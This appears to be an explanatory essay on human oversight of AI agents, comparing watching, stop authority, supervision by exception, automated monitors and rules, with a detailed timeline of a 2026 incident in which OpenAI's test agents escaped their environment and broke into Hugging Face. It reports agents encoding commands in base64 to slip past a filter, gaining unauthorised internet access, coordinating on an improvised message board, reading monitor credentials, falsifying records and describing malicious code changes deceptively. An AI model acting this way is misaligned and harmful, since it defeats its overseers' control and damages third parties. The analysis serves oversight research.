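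None of this requires people to post, or even to watch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a person can control a system from a distance and well in advance, for example by limiting where it operates. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if the city gives it a separate lane. By the same logic, a forum's operators could refuse entry to any agent with access to private files and leave the rest alone. The theory gives little support to the view that watching is enough, but it also does not support demanding that someone be ready to interrupt at every moment. Control does not guarantee good behaviour either, since an owner who orders an agent to flood the forum with spam is in control of it if it obeys.

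### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that some agents should not exist at all. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The paper mainly argues that risks to people increase as users hand over more control to an agent.

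One scale sorts AI systems into five levels by how much control the model has over what the program does. At the first level, the program only prints the model's answer. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs, and at the fourth, whether to continue to another step. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. Humans have full control at the first level, and control shifts to the system by the fifth.

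To work out how risk changes along this scale, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from companies, industry surveys, news articles and research. They sorted the benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as privacy and accuracy, and considered how more autonomy would affect each. An inaccurate model may select the wrong tool if selecting tools is all it does, but if it runs many steps, its errors build on each other. Steps that look safe separately may also cause harm together. If an agent operates a computer as a person would, it can delete files or charge a stored credit card without setting off any warning.

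Security changes most at the top level of autonomy, where an agent can write its own code and could create a breach nobody foresaw. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues grant that some benefits also grow with autonomy, since agents need less guidance and, if they are accurate, save more time. But they found no clear benefit in going all the way to full autonomy.

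Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Those people had a second source of information and a say in what happened next. Mitchell and colleagues want humans to have both with AI agents, through access to the environment in which an agent operates and the ability to say no. A reader of Moltbook has some of that access but cannot refuse what an agent does.

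Mitchell and colleagues explain where risks might come from, but they did not run agents at different levels of autonomy and count the accidents, so they cannot tell how quickly risk grows or whether it grows at every level. Feng and colleagues point out that a user who does not understand the work can introduce errors by intervening.

The proposed ban is also narrower than the title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues define "fully autonomous" systems as those that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The ban would therefore not cover a coding agent confined to a test environment, even if nobody ever looks at its work, or an agent that runs for days using only tools its developers supplied. Both could be at the top of the Feng scale. Constraints can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, so a developer may set out to build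 an agent that the ban would allow and learn only afterwards that the ban would prohibit it.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes a different approach. It argues that agents that use websites on a person's behalf should be treated as that person's delegates, though it grants that a site may restrict them for good reasons, such as preventing fraud or protecting other people's privacy. When a patient cannot make a medical decision, a surrogate acts on the patient's authority and does not replace it. An agent could likewise act alone within limits set by its user, as long as it identifies itself and can prove that someone authorised it. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would supply duties of loyalty, care and obedience. An agent that also gathered training data for the company behind its model would exceed its authority.

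This is a good answer to the idea that handing over a task always means giving up control of it. It is less convincing about agents that escape their limits, because a website can learn from credentials whom an agent represents but not whether the agent is still following instructions. Delegation also requires someone who can withdraw it. The argument therefore supports letting agents act without step-by-step supervision, but not limiting people to watching them.

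### Publicity as a form of power

Readers can sometimes influence what happens, though, by alerting an owner, a journalist or a regulator. Sterz and colleagues count influence over a system's effects as well as over the system itself. Gal Nagli's warning about Moltbook's security flaws, for example, got them patched. A large audience may well also spot something that an owner has missed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68*, people noted troubling patterns in the agents' posts almost as soon as the site went live.

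The Hugging Face attack is a better test, because the company had no authority over the agents and at first did not know whose they were, yet it still went public. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models had carried out the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) followed on 24 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. On 25 July, OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers, and it published its technical report a month later. OpenAI might have done this without pressure, and the victim of an attack has more evidence and influence than someone reading a forum.

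Publicity came too late to prevent the attack, which had peaked days before anyone announced it. Outsiders also needed OpenAI's cooperation to find out what had happened, and few readers of an agent forum could get the access that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and covered a fixed range of dates. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

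Observers therefore have some power, but only through someone else, who must hear about the problem, have authority over the agent, and care enough to act in time. An observer who notices a scam developing over several weeks may well find someone to stop it, but one who sees that an agent is about to publish a stranger's medical records has a few seconds and nobody to call. If the agent has no identifiable owner, observers may not even be able to embarrass someone into acting.

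### Authority without understanding

The power to stop an agent is of little use to a person who cannot tell when to use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents are usually in this position. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of its steps and giving it permission to continue. The record, which includes the agent's reasoning, tool choices and changes of plan, grows faster than anyone can properly review it. It may also be misleading, since the reasoning an agent writes down does not always reflect what drove its actions. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, which is easy to miss in either agent's log.

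Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in which machines do more of the work and their operators lose the skills and awareness they need when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, and that training could make it worse. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work, tired users who approve anything fluent will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it. Some of their evidence for the decline in skills also comes from tasks quite different from supervising an agent. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

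Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that using them takes attention and judgement, which long use of agents weakens. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such systems yet and users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

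Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, sees a similar loss of control in institutions. Each decision to delegate a task to an agent may be rational, but together these decisions leave people with formal authority over work they no longer effectively control. He compares evaluating AI models one by one to regulation before the financial crisis, which examined individual banks but not the financial system. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and in his view what they did together can't be explained by examining any single model.

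These arguments undermine the idea that authority alone makes someone an overseer, but they do not show that watching is enough. Someone who cannot understand an agent's log oversees the agent no better by reading the log than by approving the actions it describes. The four conditions already require knowledge as well as power, so the position still holds in a more demanding form. An organisation that gives someone a stop button must also make sure they can tell when to press it.

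However, stopping an agent usually takes less understanding than approving its work. To approve a database change, an overseer needs to know that it is safe, but to stop it, they may only need to notice that nobody can explain it. To stop her agent from deleting her emails, Yue had to notice the deletions and get to the computer, but she did not have to work out why they were happening.

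## The case for stepping in by exception, and the case for rules over watching

If stopping an agent takes less understanding than approving its work, an organisation could drop most approvals and concentrate on stopping agents when necessary. Supervision by exception follows this idea, with software that can do most of the reading and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Other critics of pure watching doubt that anyone at a screen can do much to make agents safe, even with good alerts. They would rather decide beforehand what an agent can access, who is responsible for it and what happens if it breaks a rule.

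### Keeping the off-switch, dropping most approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention. They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to configure, or by turning off all permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. Vorwerck (2026) adds in *Running auto mode in production* that approvals also delay work, especially when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

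Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) describes how users can keep control of an agent, rather than only watch it, without approving every action. They can set a different permission for each action, for example letting Claude read a calendar freely but requiring approval before it sends an invitation. For tasks with dozens of steps, Claude Code has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan, then supervises the steps by exception and can interrupt while Claude carries them out.

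Stepping in by exception requires someone or something to recognise the exception, and sometimes the agent does. Anthropic gives the example of Claude submitting receipts from a business trip when a hotel bill exceeds the nightly limit. Claude does not have that figure, so it might pause to ask whether to look up the company's expense policy. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks.

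But an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not recognize that it needs to ask a question, and one that has followed a prompt injection may be pursuing someone else's goals. Supervision by exception therefore also needs an automated monitor. This is separate software, often another AI model, that reads agents' activity and raises alerts or blocks actions.

### One alert, from the action to a human decision

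In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, monitored 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Most of the rest came from custom and local setups that the monitoring did not yet cover. The monitor had access to everything an agent saw and did, including its commands and written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

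Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program, and a security filter blocks a command the agent tries to run. The agent rewrites the command in base64, which encodes text as a jumble of letters and numbers, and the filter no longer recognises it. The monitor decodes the text, finds in the agent's reasoning that it was avoiding the block, and checks whether the engineer asked for this. It then rates the case as serious and raises an alert. OpenAI has caught its agents using this trick to get round monitors.

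A human reviewer opens the record and has to find out whether the command ran, what it changed and whether the engineer had agreed to it. If the agent only listed files, the reviewer might close the alert and pass the example to the people who train the model. If the agent is uploading the company's code to the public internet, the reviewer has to shut the agent down at once or escalate the alert to someone with the authority to act.

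The encoded command has probably run before the reviewer sees it, so this kind of monitoring is better at limiting damage than at preventing it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", as Vorwerck describes it, a classifier model checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look harmful. This can protect the files, but software makes the decision instead of a person.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "oversight layer" for a monitor combined with an interface through which someone can intervene. That person can intervene without shutting anything down, for example by rejecting a single action or by giving an agent stuck in a loop the information it needs to continue without starting again. Without the interface, the person who receives the alerts sees more but can still only observe.

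OpenAI's monitoring also found agents calling other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions. In one case, a model that had received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times began writing commands to whatever was asking, including one to delete its security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, and by March it had found no sabotage or scheming. The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as some they hadn't. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they happen to notice, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an agent that was trying to fool it.

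### When the monitor becomes the overseer

Anyone who sees only alerts depends on the monitor to choose them, and critics object that this makes the monitor the real overseer. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier checks each of the agent's tool calls, where the user would once have seen a prompt. This is now the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

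According to Backslash Security, a software security company, Anthropic's own figures are that the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of legitimate actions but missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user intended. Users can hardly overrule the missed actions, since they never hear about them.

The problem is worse if the agent and the monitor run on the same model, because a model that had begun to scheme might not report its own copies. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitoring agreed that this was a concern but said the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly an obsession with finishing the task. Several monitors, including older models, also read each session. The researcher expected that an agent planning to evade the monitors would reveal the plan in its written reasoning, which current models seem unable to control. This is a reasonable case for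 using the strongest model as a monitor now, but it depends on behaviour that future models may not share.

Supporters of supervision by exception also reply that people were not really overseeing the agents before, because someone who approves everything without reading it stops nothing. A classifier checks the thousandth command the same way it checked the first. Backslash Security agrees that the classifier is almost certainly better than the human it replaces, but calls that "a low bar". People also still choose what the monitor looks for and decide the serious cases.

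This reply is largely a concession that the monitor does most of the overseeing. People then have to oversee the monitor, which they cannot do by reading alerts, since the alerts leave out everything the monitor missed. Somebody would have to read a sample of sessions that raised no alert, or plant some misbehaviour and see whether the monitor catches it.

People may be even less directly involved when agents deal with one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that real-time human oversight of agents' markets will often be impossible, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They propose that AI overseers enforce basic rules and flag anomalies, and that automated adjudicators put temporary holds on suspicious accounts or transactions while collecting evidence. Human experts would see only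 the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases, once those cases had passed through both layers of software.

### How a human overseer can make a bad system look safe

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are unable to do the overseeing these policies expect. The policies nevertheless legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by giving the impression that a human will catch the mistakes.

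In a hypothetical welfare office, a caseworker must review every accusation made by fraud-detection software. The software often accuses honest claimants. The caseworker has hundreds of files and no way to check how the software reached its results, so she nearly always agrees with it. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office and the company that sold the software can both point out that a human made the final decision, whereas without her they would have had to defend the software.

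Green proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. In the welfare example, the office would have to show that caseworkers can spot false accusations before any family depended on them to do so.

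Green's demand for evidence applies to AI agents too, although he was writing about government algorithms and a private company has no electorate to ask for approval. A company that defends an agent by saying its staff monitor it should be able to show how often they catch its mistakes. Supervision by exception needs the same evidence, because a company can avoid blame by pointing to a queue of alerts as easily as to a caseworker's signature.

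### Limiting what agents can do

An organisation can limit the harm from an agent's mistake even if nobody can be sure of catching it. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage, or "blast radius", grows as agents gain abilities and access. The company considered the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview too large for general release in April 2026. Controlling an agent's environment is one way to cap the damage.

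Chan and colleagues compare this approach to road safety, which depends on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as on training drivers. They call the equivalent for AI agents "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world.

Much of this infrastructure depends on knowing who owns an agent. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links that identity to the agent, as a registry links a car's number plate to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only for good reason, such as a legal case. Each running copy of an agent could also carry an ID that connects it to any subagents it creates. An investigator could then trace a harmful task even if the agent had split it into harmless-looking pieces.

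IDs like these could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the company had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attacking agents' traffic and ask it to intervene. IDs would probably work better for careless owners than for deliberate attackers, who have good reason to remove or forge them.

Limits on permissions work even if nobody knows who owns the agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and receive access only to the tools and information for that role. If an attacker then uses a prompt injection to tell the data analyst to email customer records to a stranger, the attempt fails even if nobody is watching, because the agent has no access to email.

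Reputation gives agents' owners a reason to behave well. Tomašev and colleagues describe in *Virtual Agent Economies* how a marketplace could issue a signed digital record of an agent's completed sales, which a buyer's agent could check before trading. For high-stakes tasks, *Distributional AGI Safety* adds a deposit, which would go to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. An owner with money at stake might instruct the agent more carefully.

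Liability would cover harm that these measures fail to prevent. Tying an agent to a legal owner gives a victim someone to pursue, but harm may also come from many agents acting together. Both Google DeepMind papers suggest borrowing from company law, under which a firm can be held liable as a single entity without anyone having to work out which employee was at fault.

Chan and colleagues also want services to be able to reverse what an agent has done, as banks void fraudulent payments. They warn that easy reversals could make users less careful about monitoring their agents, and no service can reverse a physical injury.

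### A market with a boundary

The Google DeepMind researchers combine many of these measures in proposals for bounded markets, in which agents trade with one another behind a partial barrier. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" to mean how much such a market and the outside world can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anyone, but a wide-open one could spread its crises to everyone else. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that experts attribute to automated trading. They expect a wide-open market to emerge by accident unless people deliberately build something else.

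*Distributional AGI Safety* describes the barrier in more detail. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and have people verify payments and other outputs before they affect the real world. If transactions suddenly surged, automatic "circuit breakers" would make trading more expensive for the agents involved or limit how often they could make requests. In an emergency, the circuit breakers would pause all non-essential activity. The operators would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

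These markets would still include human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene, perhaps staffed by certified professionals. They also acknowledge that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its outputs at the boundary. People would therefore still have to give prior approval where mistakes do the most harm, and they may have far too much to approve. Many of the other measures also need further development before anyone could rely on them.

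### Certifying how independently an agent may act

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates for agents. Each certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent with a particular model and tools could operate in a particular environment. For example, a developer might want to certify a purchasing agent at level four of five, where the user approves consequential actions.

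To apply, the developer gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at the fourth level and no higher. For the purchasing agent, the evidence might include records of it stopping to ask before every payment. The certifying body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

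The certifying body then runs its own private tests. It might keep a user on standby and record how much involvement the agent needs to complete its tasks. If the agent sometimes pays without asking, the application fails, and the developer can submit a revised agent or a better case. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for the fourth level, which other developers and agents can read in the agent's metadata. A supplier's agent could then expect a human to confirm any order.

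The certificate covers only the version and environment that the body tested. If the developer adds a tool for editing databases, or moves the agent to a different kind of workspace, the agent may behave differently, so the developer has to apply for renewal. The body can review minor changes more quickly. But because developers update agents often, renewals could easily become a constant expense or a formality.

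A certificate would also be a better guide to an agent's independence than to the danger it poses. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money alone is not much riskier than one that needs only a user's simple approval first. A fourth-level certificate would show that the purchasing agent asks before it pays, but its user might still approve every payment without looking.

### Who enforces the rules?

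The main objection to relying on rules is that somebody has to enforce them. Nobody can reliably enforce Moltbook's ban on human posts, for example. Certificates have a similar weakness if the certifying body does not do its job. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not certified, presumably because dubious sites needed a badge more.

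Enforcement is also difficult when an agent runs on its owner's computer, as OpenClaw agents do, because no intermediary company can monitor it. Chan and colleagues suggest that the people and agents who interact with such an agent could report incidents, but they note that existing public reporting systems do not commit any government or company to respond.

Giving a central authority more power could solve some of these problems but create another. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market would need some central enforcement, but warn that powerful people or a group of AI agents could take control of that enforcement. Whoever controlled the registry of identities could shut out a competitor's agents or let dangerous ones in.

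Defenders of rules can fairly reply that enforcement demands less of people than constant watching. An inspector can withdraw a certificate days after an offence, without having noticed it within seconds. Some measures also help before everyone adopts them. A company can limit its own agents' permissions right away, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other services recognise it.

Chan and colleagues do not regard infrastructure as a complete solution. Infrastructure works best alongside supervision by exception. Monitors can detect when an agent breaks a rule, and if the agent's identity is tied to its owner, the person who receives the alert knows whom to call. The four main positions on human oversight therefore overlap, but they give people different powers and depend on different things going right.

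| Position | What it gives the human | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Let agents act while people watch | A view of what agents do; usually an owner or company also keeps an off-switch | Mistakes that stay small or contained, and an owner who can reach the switch |
| Require authority as well as access | The power to question, refuse or stop an agent | An attentive person who knows when to use that power and is willing to |
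| Supervise by exception | Alerts about suspicious activity, and stop power | A monitor that catches serious problems, and someone who responds in time |
| Put rules before watching | The power to set limits in advance and penalise owners afterwards | Owners whom others can identify, limits that hold, and independent enforcers |

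## Can people who watch notice trouble in time?

The authority to stop an agent only helps if the stop comes early enough. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, a person with authority has to decide what to do about it, and the stop then has to take effect. An overseer prevents a harm only if:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm*

The time people have to prevent a harm and the time they need to do so are both counted from when the agent begins the behaviour that will lead to it. Suppose an agent starts copying customer records at noon and will publish them at one o'clock. If an employee notices the copying at 12:20, gets permission to intervene at 12:45 and needs ten minutes to shut the agent down, she stops it five minutes before publication. If her manager can't give permission until one o'clock, the agent will publish the records before she can stop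 it.

If nobody notices a problem, or someone notices and lets the agent carry on, the agent is never stopped, however good the off-switch is. People who can only read what the agent is doing also need time to find someone who can stop it and persuade them to do so. Where harm builds up gradually, a late stop still prevents some of it, as it did when Summer Yue stopped her agent from deleting her emails.

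The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California has since sued OpenAI, is an unusually well-documented test of the inequality. Unlike the public readers of Moltbook, OpenAI had security staff, monitoring tools and the authority to stop its agents at any time.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, and many to work without internet access. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in a software store that many agents shared, asking for a missing file. The store soon became an improvised message board.

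OpenAI reports that by late May an internal team had seen an agent using the board, as well as agents getting onto the internet against the rules. That was about two weeks after the first note and more than a month before the attack, so people noticed in plenty of time. But in early July, the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May. More exactly, one team knew, and the warning apparently never reached anyone who would have acted on it, so the failure came after people had noticed, in the time it took to decide what to do.

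Agents gained administrator access to the store late on 26 June. The next warning came the following day, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using a message board to move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

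Staff took about a day to notice the trouble and diagnosed it largely correctly, so the failure was again in what they decided to do. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents breaking into things may have looked to them like a hacking test going to plan.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control. Within hours of starting to look, they shut the store down and revoked the agents' credentials. But by then the agents had held administrator access for nearly nine days, and their own traffic had prompted the investigation.

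The stop did not last, either. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. A stop helps only if people use it to find out what the agents were doing, and the responders had repaired the software without realising that the agents had learned to look for ways to reach each other.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Failing to act was the larger problem, because people had noticed something in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped the on-call staff who had already found the message board. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident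 and the road ahead* (2026), used "should have" instead.

### Eleven days in July

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are in UTC, as in OpenAI's timeline). That afternoon, they started a new message board. At 04:38 on 11 July, they first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. The time to harm, measured from the first message on the new board, was about 60 hours.

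OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Noticing the problem took about 260 hours, more than four times too long to prevent the first leak of information. Deciding to stop the tests and starting to do so took another five and a half hours. If the alert had come by 23:00 on 10 July, the same response would have begun before that leak, provided the staff on duty had decided to stop the test this time.

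These figures depend on which harm is counted. On 9 July, about 16 hours after the new board appeared, agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. To prevent that, someone would have had to notice the board on its first night.

The agents also moved faster once they were inside Hugging Face. They went from running their first command on one of its servers to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday. A response of five and a half hours would have taken nearly half of that time.

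Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test to what their agents were doing. Even the alert of 19 July concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems and had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own investigation.

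The alert did not protect OpenAI, either. At 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents began reading secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. They read 956 in total, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. This time software, and perhaps a person, had detected the trouble before the harm was done, but people were too slow to decide what to do and stop the agents.

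The shutdown also took several steps over more than a week. On 20 July, responders blocked the test from running, disabled 311 sections of the software store that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that the related family of research models had been shut down, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

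Hugging Face did better, though not well enough to prevent the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software using an AI model to sort through security signals flagged the attack. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first leak. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their priority or connect them soon enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

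Much of the attack had already died down by then, for reasons nobody has explained. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. As far as anyone has established, this was the attackers' biggest setback that weekend, and it was accidental. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think some external process killed the agents.

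### Could people have read the messages?

If the agents planned the attack in writing, OpenAI could perhaps have paid people to read the agents' messages. Wijk, who works at the evaluator METR, and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Reading 70,000 items at 15 seconds each takes about 290 hours. Seven or eight people working eight-hour shifts could do that in five days, which OpenAI could easily have afforded. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, which one person could have read in about five hours.

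The agents, however, broke most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the 70,000 messages and files filled about 1.2 million entries among some 20 million in that part of the software store. Reading all 1.2 million at the same speed would take 5,000 hours, and a reader would first have to know where to look.

Messages also show only part of what agents do. To follow the rest, somebody has to read the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. A million tokens, or fragments of text, make roughly 750,000 English words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the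 investigators could focus on these 1,300 only because they already knew which agents had used the board.

Moltbook is too big for people to read, even as a list of posts. By February 2026, about a month after it opened, the forum had roughly 13.5 million posts and comments. Reading them at 15 seconds each would take about 56,000 hours, or a year's work for 28 people.

People can notice trouble by reading a sample of the messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the traffic on OpenAI's improvised board related to the attack. Anyone who read ten items at random that afternoon, and could understand them, would almost certainly have found at least one about the attack. A sample from 9 July would have contained many messages about cheating on the test, which was reason enough to stop the test.

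Random sampling works when trouble is common, but it is nearly useless for finding one dangerous post among the 13.5 million on Moltbook. A reader who checked a random 1% of them would spend about 560 hours and still have a 99% chance of missing that post.

### Reading is not the same as understanding

A person can read a message from one of these agents in fifteen seconds, but often can't understand it in that time. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it had concluded that its test task was impossible and posted the message to get suggestions. Human readers lacked the background to understand such messages quickly, but other agents seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

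Wijk and colleagues had far more help than an ordinary reader, but they still misunderstood a term in that message. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to a later agent that had taken over the original agent's work and was directing hundreds of others. Anyone who misread the name would have missed that the agents had a leading organiser.

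The investigators spent six days on site over three visits between 30 July and 16 August and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On their second visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a much fuller set. Agents had also falsified parts of some records.

AI did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts, classified what they found and picked out passages for the investigators to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered most.

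The investigators do not fully trust their AI analysts' work. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody realised for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one attacking agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, the analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

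GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped analyze the attack, was also one of the two models behind it. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they found no case of this. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors in the analysis. But no human researcher had that much time, and they could not have done the investigation without AI.

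An overseer in July who saw that agents meant to be isolated were talking to one another had enough reason to stop them, even without understanding all this. The team that saw the board in late May knew enough to ask for a pause. Some tests stopped on such thin evidence will turn out to be harmless, but delaying a test by a few days does much less harm than a break-in at another company.

The agents could also have raised the alarm themselves. OpenAI quotes some that recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, but refusing without telling anyone does not alert the overseer. Wijk and colleagues had AI search the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found between three and six that briefly considered it, and none that tried.

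### Attention during a long watch

Even messages in plain English would be hard to monitor for a whole shift. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen before they started missing submarines.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Most of the decline came early, so attention slipped even during a fairly short watch.

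The kind of task matters too. In *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979), Raja Parasuraman found that people became worse at telling signals from other events when the events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something held in memory. Reading agents' messages can be like this. A request for a password may look innocent unless the reader remembers that another agent described a system it wanted to enter two hundred messages earlier.

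People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If agents nearly always behave well, the people watching them get little practice at spotting misbehavior.

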